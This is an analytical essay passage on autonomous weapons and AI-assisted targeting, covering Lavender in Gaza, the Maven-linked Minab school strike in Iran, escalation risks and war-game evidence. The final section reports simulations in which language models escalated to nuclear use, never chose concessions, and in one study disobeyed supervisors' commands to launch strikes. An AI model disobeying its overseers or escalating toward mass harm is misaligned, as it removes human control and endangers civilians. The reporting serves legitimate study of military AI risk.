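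Suppose 20 crews receive the same bad coordinates and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing. On average, 14 will still attack the wrong place, so variation among crews is a weak safeguard. But the chance that none of them notices is less than one in 1,000, and a single refusal could stop the remaining attacks if headquarters hears about it and warns the other crews. The Uruzgan convoy shows that this does not always happen. Twenty copies of one program given the same information would be much more likely to all notice the error or all miss it.

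### Which limits still hold when the software fails

The Pentagon's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the 2012 aim of reducing both the probability and the consequences of failures, but most testing, training and cybersecurity work reduces only the probability. The harm is bounded only if something limits the consequences without depending on the part that has failed.

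Munitions are the firmest limit on the harm one fault can do. A drone with one warhead can't attack twice, whatever its software does. If an army never has more than 100 such drones active, one fault can't cause more than 100 wrongful attacks before the army launches replacements. But the limit rises as the fleet grows, and an army facing a mass attack will want to launch everything it has.

Expiry times are nearly as good if they are physical, such as a battery that runs out even if the software has gone wrong. A timer inside the faulty program may not work. DoD requires a weapon to end its attack or ask an operator before continuing if it cannot stay within its limits. The rule is sensible, but a weapon with the wrong position or time data may not detect that it has exceeded its limits. After the accident off California, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands. Off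 switches raise the same issue, because a ship's crew can disable a gun on deck by hand, while the supervisors of a distant swarm need a link that an enemy may have cut or taken over.

Staged deployment means sending a few weapons, checking what they hit, and then sending more. It works well against a fault that is there from the start, if someone actually checks. It would not have caught the F-22s' date-line fault before the aircraft reached the line, and it gives no protection against an enemy who waits to act until the full fleet is deployed.

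An army can also mix its software, so that no single flaw affects every weapon. Suppose it splits 1,000 single-use weapons between two unrelated programs, each with a 1% chance of a fault that spoils every attack it controls. The chance of losing all 1,000 attacks falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 500 roughly doubles:

| How the army uses 1,000 weapons | Average wrongful attacks | Chance of 500 or more | Worst case |
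|---|---|---|---|
| One program, all at once | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Two unrelated programs, all at once | 10 | 2% | 1,000 |
| One program, 50 at a time with checks | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

The last row assumes that the fault is present from the start and that the first check reveals it. The middle row assumes that the two programs fail independently, which is optimistic if both were trained on the same images or if one decoy can fool both. Mixed software makes the worst case much less likely but does not reduce its size.

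Horowitz, who co-wrote earlier papers in the same series as Scharre's, reassured Schneider about a rogue swarm by saying that militaries are cautious and that an accountable person would have to activate the swarm. There is some evidence of that caution. In the summer of 2025, the people behind Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field drones quickly, were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. By August, the programme had delivered hundreds of drones, short of its original goal of thousands.

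Both reasons concern how likely a disaster is. The prospect of blame may make a commander more careful about activating a swarm, but it doesn't help stop the drones afterwards, and one decision may release every weapon at once. Even if Horowitz is right that a rogue swarm is improbable, premise 4 depends on the stronger claim that one would do little damage.

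## More strikes at the same error rate: Gaza, Iran and the Minab school

An army can cause more wrongful attacks just by attacking more often, even without a rogue swarm. Suppose new software cuts an army's error rate from 4% to 2%, and the army responds by raising its strikes from 1,000 to 3,000. Wrongful strikes then rise from 40 to 60. They rise whenever the number of strikes, N, grows by a larger factor than the error rate, q, shrinks. Premise 5 of the bounded-harm argument rules this out by assuming that the amount of war stays about the same.

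The best evidence on that premise comes from Gaza and Iran, where Israel and the United States used decision-support systems to find targets faster. People still ordered the strikes, so these cases test the effects of speed and volume but provide little evidence of how a weapon would behave if it chose its own targets.

### The same staff and a longer list

Volume can also push up the error rate itself, because somebody has to check the targets. Suppose a share b of the entries on a target list are wrong, and the staff have S hours to check the whole list of N targets. Suppose also that every half-hour spent on a wrong entry halves the chance of missing the mistake. The number of wrongful strikes is then

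W = N × b × 2^(−2S/N)

With 1,000 staff hours and 4% of entries wrong, the results are:

| Targets on the list | Checking time for each | Wrong entries | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 hours | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 40 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | 80 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 15 minutes | 160 | 113 |

In this invented example, doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 targets quadruples the wrongful strikes. They grow faster than the list whenever the capacity to check targets doesn't keep up. An army that measures its error rate in a slow campaign and assumes the same rate in a fast one will underestimate its errors if checking falls behind. It can keep the rate from rising by adding checkers, or by using software that speeds up checking as much as listing.

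### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used at least two such systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the 2021 war the new system produced 100 a day. In early November 2023 the army said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets.

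Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. In it, six Israeli intelligence officers described a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army adopted its lists about two weeks into the war, after a manual check of several hundred names found that about 90% were right.

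If the program was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful attacks. The 10% also depends on what the checkers counted as a militant. One source complained that the training data had included civil defence workers, and a check that used the same loose definition would have counted them as correctly marked. The army could also change the size of the list by changing the score it required. Lowering that score adds targets and makes the average target less likely to be a militant, so N and q go up together.

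One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes per name, it would take roughly six working years. In 20 seconds an officer can notice a woman's name on the list but can hardly find out that a man had borrowed his phone from a Hamas member.

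The number of civilian deaths the army accepted in each strike may have been a bigger problem than the error rate. The officers said that in the early weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. It often struck the men at home at night, because they were easier to find there. Suppose every strike kills five members of the man's family. At a 10% error rate, 100 strikes would kill 500 relatives and ten men wrongly marked as militants, or 510 civilians in total. With perfect software, 100 strikes would still kill 500 relatives.

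The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed proportionality for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The dispute is partly about wording, because a database that combines clues about a person can serve as a prediction if an officer treats it as one. It is also about whether analysts really examined each target, and the army has not released the records that would settle that question.

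Later reporting has supported the claim about permitted deaths. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, whereas the limit in earlier Gaza wars had rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities counted about 53,000 dead at the time, which would make about 83% of them civilians. The army disputed the figures, and the database left out unnamed fighters. Even if the percentage is about right, it doesn't measure how often Lavender was wrong, because most of those civilians could have died in strikes on real militants.

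### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. By 11 March they had hit 5,500 targets, and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

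Maven played a large part in this. It suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and after a strike it helped assess the damage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days down to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

Accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps the operator work with Maven's other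 parts, most of which are older than any large language model. The two accounts that give Claude a smaller role are more detailed and probably closer to the truth. It has also been easy to confuse the number of targets struck with the number that any one model proposed.

Faster software can give analysts more time to think about each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target used to take ten hours, including 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could process ten times as many targets and spend an hour thinking about each one. This is the best case for Maven, and it depends on the army using the saved time for analysis.

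Some of it evidently went elsewhere. Staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and Maven helped them cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting might move too fast for people to authenticate the targets.

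### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was in session when the bombing began. Staff started calling parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak told the Post that he was waiting at the entrance for his sons, aged 7 and 8, when an explosion threw him backwards. More explosions followed within seconds, and both boys died.

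The weapons were American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Bloomberg counted two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that missiles hit the compound three times. If the United States launched them one after another, someone might have been able to check the results of the first strike before launching the next. Just Security wanted the military's inquiry to find out whether anyone did.

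The number of dead is also uncertain, and all the detailed counts come from Iran:

- In early March, Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175.
- By July, Iranian state media were reporting 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all.
- The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).
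- In November, Iran's ambassador to Germany gave a figure of 168 students and staff, according to Press TV's *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026), an Iranian state outlet.

The figure of 168 counts only children in one Iranian account but both students and staff in another. The prosecutor's itemised list is the most specific, and its total is close to the 157 deaths that a UN fact-finding mission reported, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

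The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. All this was visible in satellite images, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, as the Times reported on 11 March.

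One intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarised. Others reviewed the building several times over the years and did not update the record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

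The military also had a more general warning. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes that included the one on the school. Two of the sources cited "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) noted that the alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

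An alert that a record is old is easy to ignore if most of the records are old, and it doesn't show that a particular building has become a school. But if it takes half an hour to compare a fixed target with recent imagery, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in ten hours. The school, unlike a mobile missile launcher, would not move while they checked. The United States had also chosen when the war would start, so it had set the deadline that left no time to check.

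### Who or what got the blame

The first official explanations blamed people. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were responsible, but officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and an internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official told the Post much the same.

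In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. It reported that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Nobody from the depleted civilian-harm staff had reviewed the site. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

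Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates this evidence. The inquiry reportedly named AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has not said even this officially. The March and September accounts can be reconciled. The March reports explain that the label was false because people failed to update a record, and Bloomberg's September account helps explain why nobody caught the error in time.

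Everyone involved has some interest in the answer. Commanders look better if the software was at fault, and the Pentagon has made Maven central to its plans for future wars. Palantir, which supplies the software, looks better if the problem was the data. It told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

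A full report would help, but the Pentagon has not released one. The officer leading the inquiry submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Cohen. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By early July the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. One official said the independent inquiry had replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November Press TV reported that the results were still unpublished.

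In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that leaving the database out of date was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as lacking credibility. Just Security, writing when only the preliminary findings were public, thought a war-crimes case would be hard to make unless commanders had intended to hit a school or had received specific warnings. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. CNN's later report makes that charge look stronger, but a warning about old data is less specific than a warning about a school.

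### When every part works

By most engineering standards, no system malfunctioned at Minab. Maven reportedly recommended a building that the official database listed as military. The coordinates matched the building, and the missiles hit it. A tester scoring Maven's recommendations against that database would have counted the school as a correct answer.

A very low error rate can also include a mistake as deadly as this one. There is no reason to think the school was the only mistake among the first day's 1,000 targets, but if it had been, the error rate would have been 0.1%, far lower than any human crew is likely to manage. That one mistake would still have killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

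Whether to call it an AI failure depends on what people were entitled to expect of the software. Palantir's defence is reasonable if Maven was only supposed to display and rank what the intelligence agencies supplied. But some of the staff thought it was also looking for problems in the data, so they relied on the software to check while Palantir considered checking to be somebody else's job. Just Security suggested that such a system may have "laundered" an old error by making a ten-year-old label look like fresh analysis. An officer who sees a target ranked on a screen may not think to ask when anyone last reviewed it.

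A comparison with what would have happened without Maven is more useful for the bounded-harm argument. The false label would have been in the database anyway, and the base next door was an obvious target in any war with Iran. An army with enough human planners might also have struck it on the first morning.

But speed may also have raised the death toll by bringing the strike forward. If CSIS's tenfold estimate is right, the older methods would have allowed only about 100 strikes on the first day, leaving many of the 1,000 targets for later. Parents were already collecting their children when the missiles arrived. A strike on the same building two days later would have been just as mistaken, but it would probably have hit an empty school. If so, software that never mislabelled anything could still have added most of the deaths at Minab by allowing so many strikes at once. Nobody can be sure,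 because planners with only 100 strikes might have put the base near the top of their list.

### Old mistakes and shorter wars

Defenders of AI targeting can point out that armies made this kind of mistake long before they had the software. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. American aircraft bombed it and killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site, much as Central Command's staff reportedly assumed that Maven would. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin". In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

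This is a good reply to the claim that AI introduced stale data to war, but it doesn't answer the point about volume. If one record in 500 hides a civilian building and nobody rechecks the list, an army that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a building about once every ten days, which gives it a chance to learn from the first mistake before it makes another. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two on the first day, before news of either can reach the people approving the next strikes.

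A more hopeful reply is that faster campaigns may end sooner. Wrongful strikes over a whole war depend on its length as well as its pace:

wrongful strikes = strikes per day × days × error rate

If software triples the daily strikes and halves the error rate, the total number of wrongful strikes falls as long as the war lasts less than two-thirds as long. An army with a fixed list of targets adds no strikes by working through it in a week instead of a month. A fast start can also save lives in the places the enemy would have attacked. The Post's sources said the pace of the American strikes had reduced Iran's ability to counterattack, and a launcher destroyed on the first day cannot fire at a city on the second.

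But the target lists have not stayed fixed. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the Iran war. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force had tended to run short of targets, which limited the bombing, and the Gospel helped to remove that limit. Fast targeting also did not end either war quickly. The fighting in Gaza continued for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, and in July 2026 CNN was still reporting American strikes on Iran. Both wars might have lasted even longer with slower targeting, so this is only weak evidence against the reply. One possible explanation, which Defense One drew from the journalist Shashank Joshi, is that the American campaign was operationally excellent but had no clear mechanism by which destroying targets would achieve the aims of the war.

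### Software that checks the list

The strongest reply is that better software could have prevented the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare old and new satellite images and read far more public information than a team of analysts. The school even appeared in a list of Iranian businesses. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to review.

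The military has moved in that direction. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relied on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

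Such a check could be much more useful than an alert about the age of a record. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are really civilian buildings, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the genuine targets, which is about 50 more. Analysts then have 59 sites to examine instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, that is about 30 hours of work, or a day for five people. This check would cut wrongful strikes by 90%, so the army could carry out almost ten times as many strikes before it made as many mistakes as it did originally.

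The calculation assumes that the analysts get their 30 hours and that commanders wait for the answer. In February the commanders had alerts and went ahead. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Good software makes targeting staff more productive, but it can also lead an army to think it needs fewer of them.

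Albergotti, who thought AI had been wrongly blamed for Minab, also worried that automation, by allowing more strikes, could in the worst case cause deadly errors on a large scale. The new version of Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. If it flags a building and an analyst confirms that it is a school, someone must also change the record, or the building may be back on the target list in the next war.

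## Whether autonomous weapons make wars more likely or harder to stop

Faster targeting adds strikes to wars already under way. Premise 5 of the bounded-harm argument also excludes wars that a government would not have started, or would have ended sooner, if it had needed its own soldiers to fight them.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect autonomous weapons to make wars more frequent because fewer deaths on the attacker's side make attacking less politically damaging. They expect this even on the generous assumption that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They think the danger grows as the weapons improve, because a more capable machine can take over more of the fighting. Their argument rests on reasoning and historical parallels,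 and they do not estimate how many more wars to expect.

### How many extra wars would cancel the gain

Defenders of the weapons can reply with a break-even calculation. Let D be the number of people an average war kills, and s the share of them who are civilians. If there are W wars in a decade, human armies cause W × D deaths. Now let machines replace every soldier on both sides, and change nothing else. Each war then kills only its civilians, s × D people. If wars also become k times as frequent, the total is k × W × s × D, which is higher than before only if

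k > 1/s

| Civilian share of deaths | Total deaths rise if wars become more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times as frequent |
| 25% | 4 times as frequent |
| 50% | 2 times as frequent |
| 75% | 1.33 times as frequent |

If civilians are half of the dead, as in Eckhardt's survey, wars would have to more than double. That seems unlikely between strong countries, because a government with no soldiers at risk still has to fear for its cities, trade and alliances.

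But all the lives saved in this calculation are soldiers' lives. The bounded-harm argument is about civilian harm, so any increase in war raises the toll unless the weapons also spare civilians. If they cut civilian deaths per war by a share r, wars could become 1/(1−r) times as frequent before the gain disappeared. In the earlier example, autonomous weapons killed 780 civilians where ordinary drone crews killed 850. That is a cut of about 8%, and 9% more wars would cancel it.

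The calculation also assumes that both armies are automated, but automating only one can save far fewer lives. About 4,800 coalition troops died in the Iraq War that began in 2003, compared with roughly 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 civilians. Fully automating the coalition's forces would have prevented about 3.4% of these deaths, and 4% more wars of the same kind would have cancelled the gain. Casualties among the attacker's own troops are also most likely to be the main restraint when a strong country considers attacking a weak one, because it has little else to fear.

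Deaths from hunger, disease and ruined hospitals lower the break-even further, because most of the victims are civilians. A war that directly kills 50 soldiers and 50 civilians has a break-even of 2. If another 100 civilians die later from its effects, the civilian share rises to 75% and the break-even falls to 1.33.

On the other hand, the extra wars might be small. If ten wars each kill 1,000 people, half of them soldiers and half civilians, automating both armies saves 5,000 soldiers' lives. Canceling that benefit would take 100 additional wars with 50 deaths each. Some uses of force also save lives. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 made the US government reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the next year, when genocide killed at least half a million people. It might have intervened if it could have sent machines instead of soldiers.

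Defenders also point out that the same reasoning would condemn body armour. Armour saves soldiers, so it too should make wars a little easier to start, yet nobody wants to ban it. They are right to ask for consistency, but the comparison doesn't show that the effect is absent. Armour may make a few governments more willing to go to war and still be worth having because it saves so many soldiers. Some soldiers also still die wearing it, and leaders have to explain those deaths. An army of machines could remove those deaths altogether, along with the need to find people willing to fight.

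### Do drones make force easier to choose?

Remotely piloted drones provide the closest available evidence, because they already let a country attack without risking a crew. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes an emerging consensus that drones make leaders more willing to use force. Studies of American presidents, national security officials and the public all found more support for sending drones than crewed aircraft.

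The evidence on voters comes mostly from survey experiments, in which different people read different versions of the same story. In *Prone to Drone*, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces, and this increased their support for military action. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of such experiments on Americans in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and called the effects "important but nuanced".

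In one of Walsh's experiments, described in Lawfare, some people read about a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties. Others read about a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, or one that would kill civilians. Participants then rated their support on a four-point scale. Support seemed to depend more on whether civilians would die than on whether American troops would.

That result is less reassuring if the weapons are accurate and kill few civilians, because civilian deaths were the objection that mattered most to these voters. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons, argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that lower collateral damage could further weaken the American government's reluctance to strike inside other countries. A lower error rate, q, could therefore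 increase the number of attacks, N, which the bounded-harm argument treats as fixed.

These experiments probably overstate the effect somewhat. People who read that the president has chosen drones may infer that the place is too dangerous for troops, so their answer to the survey partly reflects the place rather than the weapon. Approving of a single strike is also very different from supporting a war. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz and two co-authors examined drones in six settings, from counterterrorism to domestic repression, and concluded that the consequences depended heavily on the setting.

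Autonomy adds less to this effect than it first seems, because remote pilots are already safe. But it could change where an army can fight without casualties. According to UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), states had until then used armed drones mostly for surveillance and for strikes in uncontested airspace. Weapons that keep working under jamming and don't each need a pilot could let armies fight other armies without casualties. Evidence from the use of drones against militants is of little help in predicting how governments would behave in those wars.

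### Wars that cost only machines

A war that lasts twice as long at the same intensity kills as many people as two wars, so the break-even applies to length as well as frequency. Soldiers' deaths are one of the main reasons governments give up on wars they are not winning. The political scientist Amy Zegart told Stanford that armed drones let a state sustain combat as wars grow longer and less conclusive, which makes its threats to "stay the course" more believable.

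Zegart saw this as a way to change an opponent's behaviour without ground troops. An enemy that cannot hope to outlast a drone force might give in early, or never start the fight. But Zegart was describing states with armed drones confronting states without them. If both sides have plenty of drones, each can believe it will outlast the other, and the war may continue until one side runs out of money or factories.

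Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some weaker countries and groups that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Fear of such retaliation might deter an attacker. If it doesn't, the war kills civilians in the attacker's own country, and comparing the machines with the soldiers they replaced leaves out those deaths.

### When both sides' weapons react to each other

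A war can also begin or grow without anyone choosing it. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, the triggering event is unintended, as when a faulty drone opens fire. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as a step towards war. A drone that correctly follows an order to shoot at any boat within a mile could cause inadvertent escalation. Better engineering would help prevent malfunctions, but not escalation caused by an order like this one.

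Weapons that respond to one another can escalate a fight in ways that neither side can test for alone. Suppose the Blue fleet's software answers each volley with 0.8 times as many shots as it received, and the Red fleet's answers with 1.5 times as many. An exchange between two Blue fleets would soon die out, but between Blue and Red, each round of two replies multiplies the shooting by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If a sensor fault makes Blue fire ten shots and a round takes 30 seconds, Blue will be firing about 380 shots per volley after ten minutes. If officers needed 15 minutes to approve each reply, neither fleet would have replied by then.

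More generally, if the two sides' reply factors are a and b, the exchange grows when a × b > 1. Blue can measure a on a test range, but Red has good reason to keep b secret. Aguirre notes that an army wants its weapons to be predictable to their own commanders, but weapons that fight other weapons have to be unpredictable to the enemy. The more unpredictable each side makes its weapons to the other, the harder it becomes for anyone to know how the two fleets will interact.

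CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this worry about "flash wars", a name that recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, with more than half of the drop in minutes, then recovered much of the loss in about 20 minutes. American regulators traced the crash to a large automated sell order in a nervous market. High-speed trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices steadied after the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

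During the flash crash, an exchange could impose a five-second pause, but nobody can impose one on two hostile fleets. The stock exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. In other ways the market was more dangerous. Programs can trade thousands of times in a second at almost no cost, while drones take minutes to reach a target and eventually run out of ammunition. The flash crash did not cause a recession, and a fight between machines similarly need not cause a war, because leaders still decide what to do when the shooting stops.

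An army can reduce the risk without the enemy's agreement. If Blue lowers its reply factor from 0.8 to 0.6, the product falls to 0.9, and the exchange that began with ten shots ends after a total of about 250, even though Red has changed nothing. According to Breaking Defense, expert players in a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution similarly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejected or broke them. However, a fleet with a low reply factor will fire fewer shots than it receives when the attack is real.

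In a war game RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much freedom their systems had in order to show resolve. Giving up the ability to back down makes a threat more believable, but it also makes an accident hard to stop. RAND's analysts thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They called the study exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

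### A lost drone and a lost crew

The best evidence on the other side comes from Lin-Greenberg, who simulated the same crisis seven times with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people on board killed. The scenario was otherwise the same.

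None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. The discussions also differed, with players on the drone teams making jokes and one team agreeing that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a survey, 158 American officers similarly favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

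Governments have shown restraint after losing a drone at least twice. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that having nobody on board made a big difference.

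This supports the bounded view, because it suggests that replacing crews with machines can stop an incident from becoming a war. A government can also pay for a lost machine, which it cannot do for a lost soldier. Lin-Greenberg later argued in a book that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Leaders who want to respond to a provocation can choose a step less dangerous than sending a pilot.

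But if shooting down drones carries little penalty, countries may do it more often, as Lin-Greenberg found in another war game. The total risk depends on how many shootdowns there are and how likely each one is to start a wider conflict. If a border has ten shootdowns of crewed aircraft in a decade and each has a 10% chance of starting one, we should expect one wider conflict. If the chance is 1% for drones, fifty shootdowns would lead to an average of 0.5 conflicts, and 200 would lead to two. Lin-Greenberg also warned that countries may lose patience after repeated losses. One of the drone teams planned to send fighter jets to escort the next drone, which would put pilots back in danger, and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

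The result also depends on whether the side deciding how to respond has lost a machine or people. In these games, the American side lost a machine. If an autonomous weapon sinks a patrol boat and kills its crew, the other government has no more reason to forgive the attack than if a sailor had fired. Restraint also takes time. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide that a Predator was not worth a war, while the Blue and Red fleets could go through 60 rounds in that time.

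### Language models in the leader's chair

Several researchers have put language models in charge of whole countries in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that tested five models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation. All of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. These early results are now mostly of historical interest. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that some of 12 newer models disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations.

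In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

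The models also seldom de-escalated. Eight of the available actions involved some concession, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

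Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action and disclosed the mistake only to that model. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident. But it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once, without an accident.

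*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results from a larger test. It used 76 escalation scenarios in which a model advises a nuclear-armed country and picks one of five responses. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

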